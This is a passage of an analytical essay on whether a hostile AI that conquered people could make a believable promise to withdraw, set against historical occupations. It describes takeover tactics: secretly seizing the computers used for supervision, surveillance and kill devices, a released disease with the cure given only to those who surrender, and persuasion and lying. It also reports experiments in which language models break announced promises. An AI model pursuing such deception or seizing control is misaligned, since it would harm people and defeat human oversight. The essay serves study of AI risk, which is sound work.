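Expecting foreign rule to end can thus make people either wait or fight. Hope that the occupier will leave voluntarily raises their estimate of q, the chance that waiting will bring self-rule, while hope that somebody else will drive it out raises their estimate of r, the chance that resistance will succeed. In the earlier table, resistance was worth −25 to the crushed population. If hope of rescue raised its estimate of r from 0.05 to 0.35, resistance would be worth 5, and the population would fight.

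But rescue might come whether or not people fight, and then it makes sense to stay alive until it does. Lithuanians had mostly done this under the Germans, when their underground kept its men in reserve for a fight for independence. The Polish Home Army held back from a general rising for most of the war. It rose in Warsaw in August 1944, when the Soviet army was close, but the Soviets did not come to its aid and the Germans crushed the rising in two months. Hope of rescue seems to have affected when people fought at least as much as whether they fought.

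Lithuanians had another reason not to wait at home after 1944. The Soviet police were arresting people for what they had been before the war, the army was conscripting young men, and new laws ruined the larger farmers. Draft dodgers, deserters and people whom the police had pressed into informing went to the forest because it looked safer than the village. According to HistoryNet, the early partisans told themselves they only had to hold out for a while until the Americans came.

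The inequality needs another term for this. Let d be the loss that people expect from obeying:

**q·δ^T·S − d ≥ r·S − k**

When q is zero, the crushed population still complies if d is below 25. If d is above 25, it fights even with no hope of rescue, because obeying is worse than resisting. Something similar happened in France after February 1943, when the Vichy government began conscripting young men to work in Germany. Tens of thousands went into hiding, and some joined the armed bands of the maquis. These men needed assurance that they would survive more urgently than they needed a date for the occupier to leave.

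The Soviet Union beat the Lithuanian partisans by changing its methods. Large army sweeps found little in the winter of 1946–47, when partisans worked on farms by day in groups of no more than five and gathered at night to attack. Reklaitis, drawing on Soviet secret police files, describes how a specialist, Major Sokolov, organised false partisan bands. His first band failed because twelve of its eighteen members spent their time stealing. He then recruited captured partisans, who knew how to talk and dress like the real ones, and staged gun battles with Soviet troops to win the trust of local farmers. The farmers put the false partisans in touch with real ones, and the army moved in.

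In 1948 and 1949 the Soviet authorities also deported about 70,000 people from Lithuania, many of them farming families, and forced most of the remaining farmers into collectives. The partisans lost their food and shelter as well as their secrecy. Organised resistance ended around 1952, and the police caught the last leader, Adolfas Ramanauskas-Vanagas, in 1956. Vardys gives estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 partisans killed. Hope of Western help had also faded by then, so it is hard to say how much this disappointment contributed to the defeat.

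### The costs of ruling without consent

The Soviet Union suffered heavy losses in holding Lithuania. In 1961 the director of the Lithuanian Communist Party's history institute told an American journalist that about 20,000 people had died on the Soviet side. The fighting also reduced the area under cultivation between 1944 and 1947, and the new collective farms started out poorer than those in Estonia and Latvia.

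People who don't fight an occupier can still refuse to work. About 100,000 miners in northern France went on strike in May and June 1941, mainly over food and pay, and Germany lost around half a million tonnes of coal. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect overdue reparations, miners and railwaymen refused to work for them. The German government supported the strikers by printing money but gave up after eight months because the currency had collapsed, and France then got its coal. Strikers need somebody to feed them, which is one reason these strikes seldom last.

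Revolts often come when a ruler's control weakens, even if its rule is becoming milder. In 1956, three years after Stalin's death and months after his successor denounced him, Hungarians rose against their communist government and the Soviet troops supporting it. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died, according to VilNews, a Lithuanian news site. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies sent more than 200,000 troops into Czechoslovakia to stop a reforming communist government. After Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1989 that Soviet troops would not intervene again, most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell by the end of the year.

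A ruler that does not promise to leave cannot easily tell how much the calm depends on its troops, because people who fear it hide what they think. It can keep the garrison small if people believe reinforcements will come, but it must be willing to send them. A ruler that used machines instead of garrisons would face different burdens.

Repression can also leave resentment that lasts for generations. *The Origins of Common Identity* compares the parts of Alsace and Lorraine that Germany took in 1871 with neighbouring areas that stayed French. People in the areas that endured repressive campaigns against their identity feel more attached to their region today and want more autonomy. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) makes a similar comparison in northern Italy, where Germany in effect annexed some border provinces in the Second World War and left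 the rest under Italian Fascists. The annexed areas suffered harsher persecution and gave more support to radical opposition after the war. Neither result means that Germany would have lost control of these regions anyway, since it left both because it lost wars to other states.

### Whether a promise is necessary

As a general rule, the fourth premise is false. The conquerors of the Alsatians, Czechs and Taiwanese meant to stay and did not promise them self-rule, yet for most of the time these peoples did not resist enough to matter. Egypt was quiet for decades under a promise that nobody believed. The Lithuanians resisted on a scale that few peoples have matched, but Soviet leaders thought the country worth the losses and kept it for another four decades.

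Algeria is the best case for the premise, and it differs from Lithuania mainly in who ruled it. The families of French conscripts voted, newspapers reported that the army was torturing prisoners, and in a referendum in January 1961 three-quarters of French voters supported self-determination for Algeria. Soviet citizens had no such vote, and censors kept the Lithuanian war out of their newspapers. Resistance that forces one conqueror to leave can therefore have little effect on another.

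A believable promise still helps when people are able to fight, as Cuba and the Philippines suggest. Conquerors have managed without one by combining force, informers, local officials and a bearable daily life. A bearable daily life matters a good deal, since the fiercest resistance in Lithuania and Poland came from people who were not safe even if they obeyed. Force worked better when people also had some reason to obey.

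One large disadvantage of the substitutes is that the conqueror has to maintain them for as long as it stays. The Soviet Union maintained them in Lithuania for more than forty years. In 1988 it began to tolerate open opposition there, and by September 1991 it had recognised Lithuania's independence.

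## Whether a hostile AI could make such a promise believable

A hostile AI might need less force and fewer informers if people thought it was going to leave. But according to the fifth premise, an occupier that means to stay cannot convince people that it will leave.

A promise deserves belief when people have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, though people can believe a promise without good reason. A hostile AI that wanted a quiet surrender would only need people to believe its promise. But if even a sincere AI could not show that its promise deserved belief, people would have grounds to dismiss every such promise, and a lying AI could succeed only by deceiving them.

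A promise can also be worthless without being a lie. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes from the philosopher John Searle the idea that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot do what it promises, and applies this to agents built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Such an agent may promise something it is unable to do. A hostile AI that expected to replace itself with a more capable version could likewise make an empty promise if it had no way to make its successor keep it.

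### Why a superior AI might not keep its word

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bargain made before any conquest. People who could still shut down a young AI let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In return, it agrees to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that people would like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, advises people to refuse, because the AI would have no sense of honour and no practical reason to keep its promise.

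The practical argument is that people who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to be honest, since a cheat loses future business. That reason disappears when one side becomes so strong that the other can never retaliate. MIRI gives the example of European powers taking land they had guaranteed to Native Americans by treaty, once those peoples could no longer resist. MIRI grants that Europeans kept some of these treaties, but attributes this to human honour, which it does not expect an AI to have.

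In the occupier's inequality, H + R > V, both H and R would be very small for a far superior AI. If machines did the work of holding the territory, H would include no soldiers' wages or bereaved families. R would be close to zero because the AI would have no voters or allies to offend. With V at 10, H at 0.5 and R at zero, the burden of staying would be a twentieth of the benefit.

The size of V is less certain, since an AI might have little use for land or human labour. But a free population could build another AI, which might compete with the first, so granting full sovereignty would be dangerous for the AI even if it did not want the territory. It might instead offer self-rule with a permanent ban on AI research, much as the United States left Cuba but kept the right to return.

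### Used cars and readable minds

Even if an AI had bound itself to leave, people would still have to tell it apart from one that was lying or was mistaken about what it would do later. MIRI compares their position to that of someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The salesman knows which kind he has, says that it works and asks $8,000.

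If the buyer cannot tell working cars from broken ones, he should pay only if he thinks this one has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. Below that, even honest salesmen lose the sale. MIRI then supposes that the salesmen can tell which customers know about cars. They sell working cars to mechanics and offer broken ones to everyone else, so their honesty towards mechanics should not reassure an ordinary buyer.

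That is a worse position than in the earlier calculation of how an act changes belief, which assumed that a fixed 30 per cent of occupiers were sincere. In the car market, the share of honest offers depends on whether the buyer can detect a lie. People who cannot read an AI's intentions should therefore expect fewer sincere offers than people who can.

Agents that can read each other's code may escape this problem. MIRI explains how using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Whatever the other does, each prisoner serves less time by informing, so both inform and serve three years, although both would have preferred two.

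MIRI's researchers wrote programs that play this game after examining each other's code. One of them, FairBot, stays silent if and only if it can prove that the other program will stay silent. Two FairBots both stay silent, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots stay silent. If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and stay silent, which would make the statement true. The system can prove that much, so it can also prove that both stay silent, and they do. FairBot informs on a program that always informs, because it can't prove that the program will stay silent.

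To use this method, an occupied population would have to work out from the AI's internals what the AI would do years later, and refuse any AI that failed the test. MIRI emphasises the refusal as well as the test, because an AI has no reason to be honest with people who would have accepted "any old AI". A crushed population cannot credibly threaten to refuse, so the AI gains nothing from being sincere.

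People cannot tell whether a hostile AI would keep its promise. Training sets billions of numbers inside a modern AI, and nobody can yet interpret them well enough to predict its behaviour in a new situation. The AI could supply tools for interpreting them, but people would have no independent way to check the tools. They would also have to predict what the AI would become after improving itself. MIRI compares its promise to one made by a four-year-old, which few people feel bound to keep as adults.

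MIRI's argument depends on how little people now understand about AI systems, and research could change that. But the research would have to succeed before a conquest, because afterwards the hostile AI would control the laboratories and people would have little reason to trust their results.

### Bargaining with an AI that is still growing

A weaker AI would need people's agreement more, but might have as much trouble getting it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's account of war to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He expects such AIs to become steadily stronger as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps to improve suddenly or begin to improve themselves. The AI could then gain next year by reopening a bargain that reflects this year's balance of power.

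A numerical example shows when this prevents agreement. Suppose that people and an AI share resources worth 100 a year, that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them, and that each side has an even chance of winning now. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year to each. Suppose also that from next year the AI's chance of winning will be 90 per cent. People could then expect only 0.1 × 80 = 8 a year from fighting, and the AI would have no reason to leave them more than that.

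If only two years matter, the sides can still agree. People expect 80 in total from fighting now, and the AI can match this by giving them 72 in the first year and 8 in the second. Over three years, people expect 120 from fighting now, but the AI can credibly offer at most 116: all 100 in the first year and 8 in each of the next two. It could promise more for the later years, but people would know that it would have no reason to keep that promise. They therefore do better by fighting at once, even though the war would leave the two sides with less than they could have shared.

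An AI in this position would have good reason to avoid open conflict until it was too strong to need a bargain. Goldstein leaves that later stage out of his analysis. He compares an AI dramatically stronger than humans to a person stepping on an ant-hill, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in the conflict. His argument therefore covers AIs that still have something to fear from people, and MIRI's covers the stronger AIs he leaves out.

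Goldstein also points out that some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An off-switch in human hands would be an excellent guarantee of withdrawal, but accepting one would weaken the AI. Letting an AI improve itself only slightly would still shift some power to it.

Withdrawal would also be hard to define. Japanese citizens could see whether American soldiers were still in their towns. Goldstein notes that an AI might have no territory or cities of its own, and that its data centres might be inside human cities. People would have no clear border to watch it cross, and software could stay in the telephone network after the last visible machine had gone. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, which would at least provide somewhere to withdraw to.

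He also suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. An AI whose capabilities had stopped growing and that still had something to fear from people would be much like a human occupier, and some human occupiers have kept their promises. The argument that an AI's promise would not deserve belief is therefore strongest when people can no longer effectively oppose the AI, or soon won't be able to.

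### What could hold an AI to its promise

An AI that meant to leave could give people the means to hurt it, such as missiles and power stations, or destroy its own factories, until H rose above V. People could then judge the equipment instead of the AI's intentions, but they would have to be sure that the equipment worked and that the AI had kept nothing better. MIRI objects that an AI able to design strong safeguards could also design a way around them. This objection is weaker for things that people built themselves and can run without computers, such as old artillery, but they would already have been defeated while using those weapons.

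Transferring power in stages would let people test each part as they received it, but the AI may grow faster than it gives power away. Suppose it begins with a strength of 100 and hands over a tenth of what it has each year, while the rest doubles. After one year people have 10 and the AI has 180, and after three years they have about 60 and the AI has about 583. However long this continues, people never have more than an eighth of the AI's strength. If the part they received also doubled every year, they would have more than half of the total after seven years, but to grow that fast they would probably need an AI of their own that they could trust.

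A second AI might also act as a guarantor and punish the first for staying, which would raise R. It would have to be strong enough to do so and have its own reason to want people free, such as a fear that the occupier would grow stronger by exploiting them. MIRI describes how two superintelligences could secure an agreement with each other by jointly building a third AI that both understood, then transferring power to it in small portions until it could carry out the agreement.

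People could not inspect that third AI, and they would have no more reason to trust it as guarantor than to trust the occupier. If it could read the occupier's code, it could also make a reliable deal with the occupier at people's expense, as France did with Britain over Egypt in 1904. Two AIs could make such a deal with more confidence than two European governments could.

Humans are better placed to make believable promises to AIs than a hostile AI is to make them to humans. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AIs that secretly work against their developers but are still too weak to take over. In return, such an AI might reveal its aims or stop sabotaging safety research. AIs cannot sign contracts, so the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge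 whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. These arrangements give the AI someone to trust besides the developer, and they rely on courts and property rights that the developer does not control. An AI that had taken control of the courts could not use them to bind itself.

Reputation could restrain an AI that expected to deal with others it could not defeat. This would work best among many AIs of similar strength that traded with each other and penalized any that broke a promise to humans. But AIs that could read one another's code would have less need for one another's track records. They might also decide that an AI that cheats the helpless is still safe for its equals to deal with, as in MIRI's example of car salesmen who are honest with mechanics.

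### Whether AI models keep promises now

An AI that valued keeping its promises for their own sake would not need these arrangements. MIRI thinks such an AI is unlikely, because human honour is an accident of evolution. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and natural selection could not easily produce people who were honest only when it benefited them. A general dislike of cheating was an easier shortcut to evolve. Training adjusts an AI's internal numbers by a different process, which MIRI expects to produce different shortcuts.

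This argument is weaker for language models than for AI in general. They learn from human writing, much of it by people who admire those who keep promises, so they have a more direct route to something like honour than evolution did. MIRI accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals if developers train them to talk like honourable people, but expects this to fail in a superintelligence. Nobody has a superintelligence on which to test that prediction. In any case, a hostile AI's training would already have failed in other important ways. Even an honourable conqueror could exploit loose wording by promising to leave once people were "peacefully inclined" and sincerely deciding each year that they were not.

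Experiments give little evidence that current models value promises for their own sake. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models publicly announce their moves in six simple games before choosing what to do. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of them did so without saying that they were breaking a promise.

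In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), much the same team, tested whether models plan in advance to break their announcements. They had three models write a private plan before each announcement, over ten rounds. In the games with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the departures from what was announced were already in the plan. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on the situation.

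Models have also lied without being told they could. In a game about sharing a limited environment, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of the models' stated intentions were false without permission to lie, and 65 per cent with it. Some models signalled peace and then attacked. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked promises in the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before moving in secret. The models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack, and larger models were not clearly more or less reliable than smaller ones.

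Betrayal is part of the game Diplomacy, and people who deceive others in a game may still keep their promises outside it. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a promise it regarded as serious. They do show that training on human writing has not given models anything like an automatic habit of keeping their word.

AI models often fail to win one another's trust. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which 15 models played 54 matches, the models negotiated constantly but accepted only one peace offer.

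A record of honesty can nevertheless mislead an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each turn, a model announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of cases. At middle levels, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

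In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it carried out. Then, on the final turn, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation. The models were playing rival leaders in scenarios that rewarded winning, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an AI would do outside a game. But an occupier that handed back minor powers on time while keeping the decisive ones would build the same kind of misleading record.

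The three models in these games had eight ways to make a concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. The most accommodating thing any model did was go back to where the crisis had started.

### How persuasive AI already is

A lying AI would also be able to argue its case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, people rated a policy proposal for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

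The AIs moved opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat. The table shows how four groups of human persuaders did.

| Persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

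The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and still finished 4.1 points behind it. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

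The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when slowed down, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

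### Believing a known enemy

The participants were strangers paid to discuss public policy, and they had no reason to think their partner wished them harm. Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But readers learn from such a label only that a machine wrote the message, whereas an occupied population would also know that the machine had just defeated them. No experiment has tested how well an AI persuades people who regard it as an enemy.

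Americans already have doubts about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Bentley–Gallup poll in which only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

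People rely on AI despite such doubts. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which only 21 per cent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Yet 51 per cent used AI for research, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. The poll shows that people can say they distrust a source and still act on what it tells them, though asking a chatbot for facts is much less risky than handing over a rifle.

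In the earlier example, a population able to fight needed to put the chance of withdrawal above about 0.43. If its estimate started at 0.3, a shift of 12.9 points, as in these experiments, would bring it almost exactly to that threshold, and a shift of 1.9 points would leave it well short. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the experiments measured ratings of a policy rather than probabilities. It does suggest that one conversation would be a weak basis for years of occupation, but a lie that people believed only until they had disarmed might be enough. The AI could also talk to everyone every day, although nobody has yet tested whether repetition keeps the effect from fading.

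An occupying AI could also deceive people in ways other than conversation. It could control the news, as Japan's censors did when they cut the Potsdam terms. It could invent reports that it had already returned some districts to human rule, which people elsewhere would struggle to check without travelling there. It might also work through human politicians, who could announce the terms as their own and might even believe them. People would then be judging a promise from other people, so their suspicion of AI would protect them less.

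The fifth premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about whether a promise deserves belief than about whether people will believe it. Even a very persuasive AI would probably leave some people unconvinced. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start of the British experiments, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The other 52 per cent of those who talked to an AI still did not support it, and a resistance movement can begin with a far smaller share of the population.

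## Whether a hostile AI would need such a promise

People who doubt an AI's promise to leave can cause it trouble only if it needs something from them or they can hurt it. The sixth premise is that an occupier that means to stay needs the promise. Human conquerors have often managed without it, though doing so took soldiers and police and reduced production. How far an AI would face the same burdens depends on how much of its work people still do.

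### What an occupier needs from people

Human occupiers want compliance because they need labour, taxes and local officials, and because resistance kills their soldiers and angers their voters. The table compares an AI that still relies on people to run power stations, chip factories and transport with one whose machines do this work.

| What a human occupier needs | AI that relies on human work | AI whose machines do the work |
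|---|---|---|
| Labour | Needs it, in many countries at once | Doesn't need it |
| Taxes | Needs goods to feed and pay its workers | Makes what it uses |
| Local officials | Useful for organising workers and food | Software can keep the records |
| Soldiers' lives | Might lose human allies or police | Loses only machines |
| Voters' patience | Has no voters | Has no voters |

The last two rows matter most in a guerrilla war. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel points out that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat the United States with old weapons. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, answers that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from crushing the insurgents. He thinks an AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at putting down a revolt. It could watch and listen through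 billions of smartphones and make people carry devices that would kill them if they rebelled.

Shulman's explanation is incomplete, because the Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan with far fewer scruples and still withdrew after nine years. The Afghan rebels had American weapons and could retreat into Pakistan. But an AI that ruled the whole world would also have the advantage here, since rebels against it would have no foreign sponsor or refuge abroad.

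Human rulers also need people to carry out repression. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states must staff their security services with people, who can refuse orders. The Shah of Iran, for example, funded his government with oil and depended little on taxes, but he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to guard the streets. Oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and had stopped exports by the end of the year. Many soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral and the monarchy fell. A ruler who used machines to pump the oil and police the streets would not have faced these strikes and desertions.

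### How far AI still depends on people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a way to measure this dependence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings for the chips. She adds that an AI might control the world well before it became self-sufficient, while people still did some of the physical work.

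In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years. Lee does accept Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though nobody has made a careful count.

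Cotra and Lee disagree partly because Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough minds, while Lee thinks they also lack good enough bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors, heal when cut and can work for decades. Lee also stresses unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production is holding them back, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

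Evidence from factories in 2026 supports Lee's view of the present. Factories already use millions of robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but Lee says that for most tasks it makes more sense to use a simple robot and a person who brings it the parts. Humanoid robots could take over more of the remaining jobs. Makers shipped more than 22,000 of them in the first half of the year, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). But Sellers reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) that most are still in laboratories and showrooms.

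City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. In a year they completed more than 60,000 parts. At one load per part, one skilled worker could have done the same in about 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. The robots succeed 98 per cent of the time, but City News Service puts harder jobs such as wiring or welding cars at least eight years away.

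Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots would spread quickly once AI could do all the thinking that people do at work. He says current systems cannot do this. Using American government data on what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Starting from today's economy, robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

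If Binder is right, an AI could stop depending on human labour within several years of matching human minds. But he describes a peaceful boom, in which investors compete to pay for robots and many construction workers move to building the factories. An AI that had just conquered the world would be asking frightened people to build their own replacements, and some would work slowly or break things.

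### Ruling while people still do the work

If an AI needed 50 million workers, they could stop it by refusing to work, but many of them would also stop the water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries that keep their own families alive. For example, the same grid supplies a data centre and the town next to it. Chip engineers are in a stronger position because they could walk out without anyone going hungry that week.

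The AI could keep most of these people at work without promising to leave, by using wages, rations and threats as human conquerors have done. The promise might still make it somewhat easier for the AI to manage the people who are hardest to replace, who are more like the mayors and ministers of 1945 than like the general public.

The fewer workers the AI needs, the choosier it can be. To find 50 million volunteers, it would have to win over about one person in 160 worldwide, but to find 5,000 it would need only about one in 1.6 million. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because at the lower end a few defectors or captives might be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that low any time soon. He says the remaining jobs are scattered, so if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

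An AI might also wait until it no longer needed anyone. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AIs secretly gain control of the computers that people use to supervise them. People see good results, keep building robots, factories and automated weapons, and discover they have lost control only when the weapons stop obeying orders. People willingly supply all the labour for the dangerous early phase, so the AI need not promise them anything. But it must avoid discovery for years, and Shulman thinks some AIs might move early because they feared being found out or replaced by newer models. Those AIs would be the most exposed, since the large data centres they ran on would be easy to find and bomb.

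### Losing control without a conquest

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI planning it. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments adopt AI because rival governments do. Over time, states come to depend on taxes from AI companies, keep order with automated police and let software draft laws that few people can understand. Elections continue, but officials have less and less reason to care about the results.

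One argument is that governments have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Binder likewise writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments with oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a democracy with honest courts when it found oil in 1969. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of this dependence, but Norway still relies on its citizens as police and soldiers, so its example covers only part of the change that full automation would bring.

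Nobody surrenders in this scenario, so nobody asks for terms. People keep self-rule in the sense that their own people still govern them, but their government loses control of what happens. Anyone who wanted to resist an occupier would find only their own ministries, shops and employers. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't involve a hostile AI, but a hostile AI could take advantage of the same process. It would only have to be useful and let people hand over the work, so the sixth premise would never apply.

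### Survival before self-rule

An open conquest is different, because people then have to decide whether to obey. If they expect never to regain self-rule, the earlier comparison between waiting and fighting comes down mostly to safety. Let p be the chance that the ruler will kill someone who obeys, s the chance that it will kill someone who resists, and L the value of staying alive. People comply when

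**(s − p)·L ≥ r·S**

Here r is still the chance that resistance will win self-rule, and S is the value of self-rule. Suppose S = 100, L = 1,000, and people think they have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the AI (r = 0.001). The right side is then 0.1, so they comply if resisting adds as little as one in ten thousand to their risk of death. An AI that looks unbeatable can therefore get people to comply without promising to withdraw, as long as obeying is slightly safer than rebelling.

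If the AI seems likely to kill everyone anyway, p equals s and the left side falls to zero. People then have a reason to fight if they have any chance of winning. A ruler that people cannot beat therefore doesn't need them to hope for freedom, but it still needs them to believe that obeying will keep them alive.

In the summer of 1942 the Germans sent about 265,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka death camp, telling them that they were going to work in the east, and met almost no armed resistance. By the next spring most of the 50,000 or so people left in the ghetto knew what deportation meant. When German troops came for them in April 1943, several hundred fighters with pistols and petrol bombs held out for nearly a month, though few of them expected to win. The lie about resettlement had helped the Germans only as long as people could believe it, but hunger, a shortage of weapons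 and fear for relatives had also held people back in 1942.

Conquerors seldom have to kill many people to make resistance look pointless. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* uses the Dutch surrender of May 1940 as an example and counts 1,150 deaths among 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent. That count leaves out most of the soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, but including them still keeps the share well under 0.1 per cent. The Dutch could not know in 1940 how many of them the occupiers would kill, including about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

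Survival seems to have mattered more than self-rule in 1945 too, at least to people deciding whether to stop fighting. None of the Allies had promised Germans a government of their own, so such promises cannot explain why German soldiers surrendered more readily in the west than in the east. The soldiers expected much worse treatment from the Soviets, but they also had orders to hold the eastern front while civilians escaped, so fear for their own lives was only part of the reason.

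Many civilians on Saipan and Okinawa killed themselves and their children when American troops came near. Japanese soldiers had told them that the Americans would torture and kill them, so those who believed this saw no safety in surrender. Some soldiers also handed out grenades or forced civilians to kill themselves. On Japan's main islands, civilians who had the same fears obeyed the emperor when he announced the surrender, and soon found that most American soldiers left them alone.

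Fear for survival explains less about the months after the surrender. Soviet troops raped women on a huge scale, and the Soviet secret police sent tens of thousands of Germans to camps where many died, yet Germans in the Soviet zone did not revolt. Most people there could still expect to live if they obeyed. Once the war was lost, the small difference in risk between obeying and rebelling may have been enough to prevent a revolt.

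An AI could make the difference between surrendering and refusing easy to see. Shulman imagines one that releases a deadly disease and gives the cure only to people who surrender. Everyone else would see those people survive. He says that an AI's offers of good treatment "might even be true", but people choosing between certain death and a doubtful offer might accept without knowing whether it is true. The offer of a cure requires far less trust than a promise to leave in seven years, because people can see within days whether the AI is keeping it.

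### Offers short of independence

An AI could also offer people local autonomy, comfort or privileges over their neighbours. It would give up little by doing so, and people would get these benefits at once instead of waiting years to find out whether it meant what it said.

Suppose full self-rule is worth 100 to people, and autonomy, meaning control of their own schools, courts and towns, is worth 40. In the earlier example, a promise of full self-rule in seven years was worth 39 to people who gave it a 56 per cent chance. Immediate autonomy would be worth slightly more, and it would persuade even the population that valued resistance at 30. But the AI could take autonomy back later. If that population thought it had less than a 75 per cent chance of keeping it, autonomy would be worth less than 30 and they would fight.

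Keeping people comfortable might take even less from a hostile AI than promising them self-rule. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If an automated economy began at today's level and doubled every year for ten years, 1 per cent of its output would be about ten times everything the world makes now. An AI could then keep its subjects nearly that rich with a hundredth of its output. Some people would still reject its rule because being ruled by outsiders offended them, as it did many Sunni Arabs in Iraq.

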